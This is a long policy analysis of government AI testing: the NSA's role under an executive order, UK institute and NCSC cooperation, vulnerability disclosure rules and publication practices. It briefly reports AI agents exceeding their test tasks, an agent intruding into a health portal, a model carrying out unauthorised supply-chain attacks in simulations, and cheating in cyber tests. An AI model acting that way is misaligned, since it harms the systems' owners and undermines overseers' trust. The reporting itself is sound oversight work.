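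Similar incidents happened at several AI companies that summer. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: it would restrict internet access, monitor tests as they ran, and redesign them on the assumption that a model might exceed its task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several of its teams did this work with support from the NCSC, and by 1 October they could resume most testing. The agency had previously advised the institute on the design of a simulated company, and was now helping to secure the institute itself. Few other bodies could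 have done this at short notice, but the NCSC is now partly responsible for the safety of tests whose results it also uses.

According to Muncaster, the institute faced another obstacle that year because the Trump administration had blocked testers outside the United States from the newest models. Testing of these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had resumed by 12 October.

On the same day, Narayan gave the NCSC, the institute and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport a new joint task of working out how to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. Ordinary incident response is designed for a human attacker who sleeps, makes typing errors and wants something recognisable. An agent may copy itself or carry on after its operator has lost interest, and the operator may be a respectable company unaware of what is happening. Muncaster gives the example of an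 OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to detect and disclose. The institute knows how agents behave and the NCSC knows how to run a response, so this is one of the more natural subjects for them to work on together.

### CISA, the NSA and the American institute

In the United States, the NCSC's job is divided between CISA and the NSA, which belong to different departments, and the AI institute is in a third. CISA and the NSA have written a good deal of guidance together. In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May 2025 most of the same agencies published *AI Data Security*, which covers protecting the data that companies use to train and run models. The US institute did not co-author either document. Both explain how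 a company can protect an AI system it has bought, not how well models can hack, so their subject is closer to LASR's than to Zero Energy's.

The institute works with these agencies mainly through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the institute sends test results to companies confidentially. The path from a test result to a public warning is therefore less visible in Washington than in London. To improve this, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead in collaboration with the institute. CISA had earlier published a playbook on how companies could voluntarily report AI incidents.

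CISA is the obvious agency to turn American test results into advice, but it has been poorly equipped to do so. It lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and because it lacked early access to Claude Mythos, it had to rely on others' accounts of what the model could do. The NSA has more money and more secret information, and its director also decides which models count as covered under EO 14409. But as a signals intelligence agency, it has less practice explaining things to organisations such as water companies, which also have more reason to wonder what it is leaving out.

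### Other countries' arrangements

Most other countries with an AI institute also have a national cyber agency. The countries differ in where they place each body within government, and in whether the cyber agency belongs to an organisation that hacks.

| Country | Home of the AI institute | Main cyber agency | Where the cyber agency sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A network steered by the secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry | ANSSI | The same secretariat |
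| Canada | The innovation department | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | The signals intelligence agency |
| Australia | The industry department | Australian Cyber Security Centre | The signals intelligence agency |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Cyber Security Agency | The Prime Minister's Office |
| Japan | The Information-technology Promotion Agency | National Cybersecurity Office | The Cabinet Secretariat |
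| Germany | Not a founding member of the International Network | BSI | The interior ministry |

France's AI safety institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing bodies with no legal status of its own. Its arrangement looks the most military formally, because one of the two offices that steer it coordinates defence and security policy for the prime minister. That office includes the national cyber security agency, ANSSI, which is also a member of INESIA. But France keeps ANSSI separate from the foreign intelligence service, which carries out the spying. French AI researchers who work with ANSSI are therefore further removed from the people who exploit security flaws than British researchers who work with their own national cyber agency.

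Canada and Australia have their AI institutes in ordinary economic departments, while their cyber centres are inside signals intelligence agencies that may also carry out operations against foreign networks. The institutes can get advice informed by secret intelligence, as the British one can, but they have to ask another department for it. Both countries also belong to the Five Eyes, the alliance through which such agencies already share intelligence.

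Singapore's institute is at a university. The country's Cyber Security Agency, a civilian body, has published its own guidelines on securing AI systems. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which already received reports of software flaws from the public. Staff who test AI therefore work beside people whose job is to get flaws repaired, which may be the tidiest arrangement of all. Japan's National Security Secretariat and defence ministry also take part in the group of ministries that coordinates the institute.

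Germany's BSI had worked on the security of AI systems for years before the first AI safety institute opened, and in 2021 it published criteria for auditing AI cloud services. The BSI began as an offshoot of the foreign intelligence service's cipher office and became a separate civilian agency in 1991. The separation has not removed every conflict of interest, because the interior ministry supervises both the BSI and the federal criminal police, who use software flaws to get into suspects' devices.

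### When the parent agency also exploits flaws

GCHQ and the NSA collect intelligence partly by breaking into computers, which requires unrepaired flaws that their own defensive staff want repaired. If the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, learns about a weakness in a common program, GCHQ may gain from keeping it secret while every British company using that program remains exposed.

Keeping a software flaw secret has led to serious harm before. The NSA developed an attack called EternalBlue that used a flaw in Windows, and it kept the flaw to itself for years. Thieves published the attack in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, apparently after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The hospitals share the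 blame with the NSA, since they could have patched their computers sooner, but they would have had years longer to do so if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it.

Both governments reply that they have published rules for deciding which flaws to disclose. The White House released the American rules, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. "Equities" here means competing government interests. A board of officials from about ten departments and agencies weighs a flaw's risk to users against its value for intelligence and law enforcement, and also considers the effect on companies and foreign relations. The board votes if it cannot agree. If it decides to keep a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year. The Commerce Department, which includes the US institute, has a seat on the board, and the NSA provides the secretariat.

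In November 2018, GCHQ published its own process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. Its starting position is that disclosure is normally in the national interest. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and difficult cases go to a board and then to a committee under the NCSC's chief executive. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the process. Putting the head of the defensive side in charge of disputes is a real safeguard, although the chief executive still works for GCHQ. Canada's and Australia's signals agencies have published similar principles.

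Officials also argue that defence benefits from being close to offence. People who break into networks know which protections stop them, and intelligence about a hostile service's plans can reach defenders faster inside one organisation. Critics have answered that companies won't confide in an agency they suspect of keeping security flaws secret for its own use. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm out of the agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and intelligence sides.

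Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the rules work. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but that figure does not show whether, or for how long, it had used them first. For 2023, the American government reported disclosing 39 flaws, including ten that it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many it kept. The rules also have wide exceptions. The American board may be unable to disclose a flaw that a foreign partner or a company supplied under a confidentiality agreement, and the British process leaves out some flaws that allies have already reviewed.

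AI puts pressure on these rules in two ways. It could find thousands of flaws a year, while committees can debate only a few dozen, so agencies will need either a firm rule to disclose almost everything or an automatic way of sorting them. AI should also make a secret flaw less valuable. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders would find and disclose only about 6% of a given stock of secret flaws within a year. At that rate, an agency could reasonably risk keeping a flaw secret. If thousands of people can now point the same model at the same program, a rival must be much more likely to find the same flaw, which weakens the case for keeping it. An agency might still keep one for a few weeks and use it quickly.

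The published rules also don't settle what an AI institute should do if a model finds a serious, unknown flaw in a commercial product during a test. Zero Energy ran on real Windows software, and the models devised new techniques to get through it, so a future model could easily find such a flaw. In the United States, the process exempts flaws that researchers intend to disclose quickly, so a civilian tester could go straight to the manufacturer. GCHQ wrote the British rules for its own discoveries, five years before Britain's AI institute existed. The institute could easily settle the matter with a short public commitment to tell the manufacturer first, whatever its partners would prefer.

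## The classified framework of 2026 and the NSA's role

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, puts the NSA director in charge of deciding which AI models are so good at hacking that the government should see them early. It is the clearest American example of direction, in which the security side of government makes the main decisions about testing. The order is public, but the White House has not published the detailed rules, and most accounts of them come from unnamed sources.

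### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the British institute's small practice network from start to finish. The Trump administration had come into office opposed to regulating AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by early May it was discussing a kind of oversight it had once rejected.

Officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on some of their plans the week before. Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) mentions an order to create a working group on AI and a possible government review of new models. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House's cyber office was working on a rule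 that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state or local governments used them. The president signed an executive order four weeks after a White House official called talk of such orders "speculation".

The signed order was more modest than these plans. A May draft gave the government a 90-day window, which the final text cut to a maximum of 30 days. The order includes no working group with industry and no Pentagon test for models that a state or city wants to use. It does keep the idea of first access without a veto.

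The shorter window is easier on developers, since 90 days can be longer than the gap between two versions of a model, but it gives testers less time. The NNSA's pilot tests of Claude took about a year, so an agency with only 30 days needs to have its staff, computers and questions ready before the model arrives.

### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to design the testing scheme. The defence secretary was to act through the director of the NSA, and the homeland security secretary through the director of CISA. All three had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the director of NIST).

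The order does not mention CAISI, as the American institute was then called, although CAISI had announced a month earlier that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's director could pass on CAISI's advice, but the three designers were free to ignore it. The Treasury's place at the head of the list is slightly odd. The most likely reason is that it looks after the security of the financial system, and banks are obvious targets for hackers. Section 2 of the order also makes the Treasury responsible for a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

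Clause (a) required the designers to create a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. This could mean that the director sets the threshold or decides whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both. The order is less clear than that about who sets the threshold, because it also requires the three designers to determine it together. It names no official other than the director to rule on individual models.

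Before deciding, the director consults the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others in the defence department. NIST is not on this list. On paper, the designers consult Commerce while working out the test and the threshold, but the director need not consult it when making the determination.

| Step | Who acts | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
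| Designing the classified benchmark, its threshold and the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
| Making the determination on covered frontier models | Director of the NSA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others in the defence department |
| Offering a model to the government | The developer | Nobody named |
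| Choosing trusted partners | The developer and "the Federal Government" | Nobody named |

Clause (b) sets out the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that get it before everyone else. News reports usually describe this as 30 days before release, but the public could wait much longer because the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. A developer that gave the government only a week's access would still be within the terms.

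The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to improve the security of critical infrastructure, and section 2 gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might use covered models. Early access would let a bank repair its software before criminals could use the same model to attack it. It would also give that bank an advantage over a competitor that had to wait, and the order has no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner.

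Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The clause applies only to that section and does not remove the government's powers under other laws, such as those on exports.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

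The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official told Axios that unclassified information was not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, so the companies with the most advanced models helped shape rules that their smaller competitors could not read.

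The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said there was no plan to publish it. But Semafor reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

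The fullest account of the framework's contents is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), based on several people briefed on the August meetings. They said it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order instead uses a benchmark of hacking ability and makes no exception for open models. If the account is right, the framework covers more kinds of danger than the order but fewer kinds of model.

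The exemption for open models is a serious gap. The government could test an open-weight model before release like any other, and a test can prevent harm only at that point, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A 30-day review of a closed model gives defenders some time to prepare, but leading open models are only four to seven months behind at hacking, so an open model with similar skills could be released within about half a year without review. Officials seem to have seen the problem. On the day of the August meeting, they told companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

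Other reported provisions protect the developers. The government is to keep the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees can use them and log everyone who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix problems, and by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

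Smaller companies have had the most trouble finding out what the rules are. Axios' sources expected many developers with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and Semafor reported concern that firms left out of the briefings knew too little about the review to volunteer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants stronger federal rules, objected to the secrecy on behalf of the public, writing that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (quoted in Nolan, 2026).

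Keeping the threshold secret is reasonable, since a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below it. That argument doesn't apply to rules on how the government stores a model or when it has to give it up. The order also told the designers to settle the "use" requirements for models the government holds. Those requirements presumably determine whether the NSA may use a company's unreleased model in its hacking operations during the 30 days. The public doesn't know whether they allow this, though companies that have read the framework may.

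### The NSA's wish for "all" models

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). This public statement by a senior official is better evidence of the agency's ambitions than the anonymous accounts.

Taken literally, "all" goes far beyond the closed, state-of-the-art models that the framework reportedly covers. But the NSA has a practical reason to want broader access, because it cannot know that a model is below the threshold until someone has tested it. Designating models therefore requires access to some that turn out not to be covered. The agency can download and test open models without permission once they are public, so the request matters most for unreleased models, including those not quite at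 the frontier.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them down. It says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It doesn't name any of the models or attribute the claim to a particular source. "Rejected" might mean a formal refusal or only a firm request, and "pulled back" might include the Anthropic models that the government blocked openly in June.

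The same article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI made part of this public on 5 December, when they announced that they had each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

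A request to stop a line of research goes well beyond EO 14409, which covers testing models and choosing who gets them first. The government can ask for such a pause without an executive order, but the episode suggests its informal dealings with the companies matter at least as much as the written scheme. The companies took their findings to CAISI as well as the NSA, so they evidently still thought the civilian institute was worth informing.

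### How Commerce lost control of its testing institute

The trouble at CAISI started before Trump signed the order. Collin Burns was its director for only four days in April. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman writing to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, also mentioned a widespread belief that Burns was removed because of hostility to Anthropic. If that is correct, it creates a problem for recruitment, because most people learn to test the most advanced models at the leading AI companies.

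Around the same time, Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI with him. Reuters took this from The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. No public document confirms it. In this account, Commerce shared control willingly, a version that a Commerce official might prefer.

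Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, less than two weeks before the framework was due. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation, and one of its officials told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. In early November there was still no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, head of NIST since 30 June, was doing both jobs. This makes the department's account of an orderly handover harder to believe. Fall took a senior post at CSIS (2026), the Washington think tank.

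The National CIO Review's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* describes a clearinghouse called "Gold Eagle", which finds software vulnerabilities, coordinates security reviews and manages access to some advanced models. It is probably the one that section 2 of the order called for. CAISI was also missing from the list of participants. Officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo, which describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models.

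In early October Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office oversees the American intelligence agencies, though the NSA is part of the defence department and has its own director. The force's brief is much wider than intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will reach out to consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice. That is plausible, but Trump may have had other reasons.

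It was reported about a week later that three senior officials would move from the institute, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. The only source was an unnamed White House official, who blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The next public evidence was an Associated Press article of 8 November, carried by ABC News, in which two former officials said that CAISSI's officials had been asked to report "informally" to a White House office. This supports the earlier report but doesn't confirm that anyone formally changed jobs. CAISSI's page on the NIST website still gives it the same mandate as before.

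Critics of the new arrangement told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or mute the institute's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money, as it gets only $10 million a year. The second view has some merit, because the NSA's director must consult Kratsios and Cairncross before designating a model but need not consult the head of NIST. If the White House asks the institute's experts for their opinion, they might therefore have more influence on the NSA than they had through Commerce.

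The Commerce Department lost much of its control over testing, but it can still stop a company from supplying its model to foreigners, which the NSA cannot do. Lutnick signed the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic in June, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) counted him among the officials running AI policy.

### Should one agency set the standard and apply it?

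The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. The other agencies' advice is a mild check, but their officials cannot overrule the director. Because the threshold is secret, it could also change without anyone outside noticing.

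Mistakes in this kind of test are common enough to make the objection serious. Outsiders know about the cheating and the misconfigured router in the British institute's cyber tests only because the institute reported them. A similar fault in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for a long time. It might lead the NSA to delay a harmless model or, worse, pass a dangerous one.

The NSA's own hacking operations also give it a reason to want a low threshold. When it designates a model as covered, the government can get the model before almost anyone else, and a model that is unusually good at hacking is useful for those operations. Limited staff time is a reason to want a higher threshold, since every extra model takes people away from the most dangerous ones. There is no public evidence that the agency has shaped the threshold to suit itself, but there could hardly be any while the threshold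 is secret.

Under the federation's proposal, the defence department would appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, and government officials would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, already works this way, with an independent assessor testing the product and an agency deciding whether to authorise it.

The proposal would probably improve the tests' technical quality more than their independence. The defence department includes the NSA, and one of the suggested centres, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, has long done mathematical research for the NSA. The federation counts such existing relationships as an advantage, but they also give an assessor a reason not to embarrass a regular customer. If CISA or NIST chose the assessors instead, the check would be more convincing and need not be much slower.

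The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This is the easier of its two reforms, because the criteria would describe what an organisation does and how well it protects a model, and neither is likely to be secret. A small utility could then tell whether it had any chance of early access.

Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, wants to go further. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of advanced AI in a civilian-led framework. In remarks quoted by Nolan, she argued that the job "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers, so it would face the same problem as the 2024 memorandum of getting classified findings to people without clearances.

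The case for the NSA starts with its expertise. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. The claim is too strong on red-teaming, because CAISI had run dozens of evaluations, and Transformer reports that its technical staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, are widely considered some of the best in Washington. But CAISI is tiny, while tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters complex at Fort Meade, Maryland. The claim is more persuasive on encryption, since making and breaking codes is the NSA's core work.

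The agency also has the secure facilities that the framework reportedly requires, and cleared staff who can start as soon as a model arrives. A civilian institute would have to build or borrow such facilities and spend months recruiting cleared staff, which would be hard to do within a 30-day window. The NSA can also keep information secret. The companies' warnings about encryption stayed private from the summer until December. If they had leaked, hostile governments could have learned which lines of research were promising before anyone had begun to prepare.

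These are good reasons for the NSA to run the hacking tests, but weaker reasons for it to decide alone how much hacking ability is too much. That decision depends partly on how quickly hospitals and water companies can repair their systems, which CISA understands better, and on what a delay would cost developers and their customers, which is closer to Commerce's work. The order could have left the testing with the NSA and stated plainly that a group of agencies, each with a vote, would set the threshold.

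### Does the voluntary scheme work as a licence?

EO 14409 has none of the features of a licensing system, in which a company needs permission before it releases a product, an authority can refuse, and releasing the product anyway brings a penalty. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the government invites companies to take part and does not compel them. However, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), published before the final version, listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions.

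| Feature of a licence | In the order | In reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before release | Not required | Some companies changed their release plans during government reviews |
| Power to refuse | None | VandeHei reports rejections but names no models |
| Penalty for going ahead | None | Export controls, under separate powers |
| Applies to all similar products | Only to models above a classified threshold | Open models exempt |
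| Published conditions | No | No |

In August, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The framework was only days old, so this was more a prediction than a finding. Axios had used similar words in June about the export controls on Anthropic, which do not depend on the order. There is much stronger evidence for the complaint about export controls.

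The licensing argument is persuasive because the order and the export controls are connected. In June the government showed that it could force an American company to withdraw a model from the market, and any developer that later receives one of its "voluntary" requests knows this. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points to OpenAI, which initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The National CIO Review describes companies adjusting their launches while they dealt with reviews and export rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the pattern a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

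None of this proves that a company would be punished for refusing a review under EO 14409. No developer is publicly known to have refused to submit a covered model, released it and then suffered for it. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. An NSA warning could prevent a disastrous launch, and a company that wants government contracts will not want to seem difficult. If VandeHei's report of rejected models is accurate, it is the strongest evidence so far that the review works as a licence, but it needs at least one named model or confirmation from a company.

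The scheme probably works much like a licence for the few companies with the most advanced closed models, because the government can seriously hurt their business if they refuse. It does not work that way for everyone else, since developers of open models can release them without a review and many smaller companies do not know what the framework requires.

If it is a licence, it also lacks the usual protections for the applicant. A company that is refused an ordinary licence can normally ask for the reasons, compare them with published rules and appeal. Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. A company whose model the NSA has held back would also have no decision to appeal, because the NSA has not officially refused anything.

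## What the institutes publish and what they withhold

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the US institute, then called CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The pause would last while the government put the executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's story, names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials.

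All of this, including Cairncross's part, comes from unnamed sources. No written instruction is public, so outsiders do not know whether it covered every model or when it was meant to end. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. The Journal linked the instruction to a growing fear that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute over responsibilities, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold findings about the most dangerous models, but the dispute could be a reason to keep CAISI from publishing anything at all.

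Officials who replied did not deny the story. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told the Journal that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which didn't answer the question. The White House and CAISI did not immediately respond to Gizmodo.

### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Budd, 2026). His office issued a press release four days later, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

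Budd did not object to the executive order or to the NSA's part in it, and he called the agency's expertise critical. His case for publication was mostly about competition. He argued that open findings help American researchers and the companies that build AI tests, and that leading developers had come to trust CAISI's experts. CAISI had also shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and found security holes in DeepSeek's models, so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". Budd understood the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which, if he was right, would make CAISI's own reports harder to replace.

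Both CAISI reports that Budd cited are about DeepSeek, and he gave no example of a public report on an American model. The administration could therefore have satisfied most of his argument by publishing assessments of Chinese models only, which is roughly what it did.

### The reports before and after

The table lists the US institute's published assessments of particular models, but not its guidelines or general research. The date for GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an article by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). The other dates come from NIST's publication pages, the British institute's list of posts and Budd's footnotes.

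| Published | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (with the UK institute) | Anthropic, American | Closed |
| 18 December 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI, American | Closed |
| 30 September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, Chinese | Open |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, Chinese | Open |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, Chinese | Open |
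| **9 June 2026** | **The Journal reports the halt** | | |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, Chinese | Open |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI, Chinese | Closed that day, with open release planned by 27 July |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, Chinese | Open |

The halt was partial or temporary, because the next report came out 38 days after the Journal's story. The DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 reports were 77 days apart, which is close to the 73 days between the first two reports of 2025 and much less than the 140 days between the second and third. The dates alone therefore don't suggest that anything happened in June. CAISI then published three assessments in about two months, its fastest rate so far.

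The bigger change came almost eighteen months before the reported halt. The US institute has not published an assessment devoted to an American model since December 2024. Every assessment it has published since Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 is about a Chinese model. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, so it was already keeping most of its results private.

The dates fit at least three explanations. Officials may have lifted the pause by mid-July. They may have exempted Chinese models from the beginning, which would suit CAISI's mandate to assess adversaries' systems and would satisfy Budd. Or they may have stopped a particular report on an American model, perhaps Mythos, that CAISI was about to publish. The series already included no American models, so the list would look the same if such a report had been cancelled. The list does rule out a complete and lasting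 ban on public assessments.

The institute has also kept publishing its methods. By early December it had released practices for responding to incidents during AI training and testing, and was asking for public comment on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives a person.

### American models as a yardstick

American models appear in these reports as comparisons. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alongside those for the Chinese model. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. Mythos Preview earned 57% of the available points, GPT-5.5 41%, Opus 4.8 38% and GLM-5.2 21%. CAISI had turned off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters,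 to measure their full ability.

A month after the reported halt, CAISI published hacking scores for the model that had reportedly worried officials. The instruction either did not cover such comparisons or had already lapsed.

The report on Kimi K3 six days later was less specific. The written findings of UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compare the Chinese model with the average of "the most cyber-capable" American ones. On ExploitBench, the American models could run any program on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The findings show how far behind Kimi K3 was, but not which American model was the most dangerous or how much the American models differed.

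The comparisons also cover only what matters for judging the Chinese model. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models. CAISI did not explore what the American models had answered or what their makers should fix.

### What the British institute names

Britain's AI Security Institute names the American models it assesses in its published reports, even when the results are unflattering. It has published tests of whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 acted against their operators' wishes, and separate reports on the hacking skills of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill for early access, so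 publishing this was fairly brave. It has also reported its own failures, such as the August incident with AI agents.

The AI Security Institute reports much of its other work as combined trends. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of evaluations to describe how fast AI abilities are growing, but doesn't give a full account of each test. The institute said it published the report because governments, industry, civil society and the public "need clear, evidence-based insights", and called it a snapshot of wider work. Some results come out late. The institute's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models drew on internal testing from 2025.

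Chemistry and biology are the clearest omission. Since the joint test of o1 in December 2024, the institute's list of posts has included no report devoted to how much a named frontier model knows about chemical or biological weapons. The institute still publishes more general biology research. In October 2026, for example, it reported that filtering the training data of open protein models can make them safer, but that further training may undo the protection. It has said that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research because the work is sensitive.

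In Britain, whether named results are published seems to depend on the topic of the test. In the United States, the developer's nationality has been a better predictor of publication since 2025.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit that opposes what it considers abuses of executive power, went to court over the rules for the new tests. On 7 August 2026 it asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments for the text of the voluntary framework under EO 14409, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It sued all four bodies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for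 AI model release* (2026).

The same day, Protect Democracy asked for a preliminary injunction, a quick order while the case continues, to make the government process the request faster. Its complaint argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks" (Protect Democracy, 2026). New models were already going through the review, and Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew legal protections that the government said its Gold Eagle clearinghouse needed.

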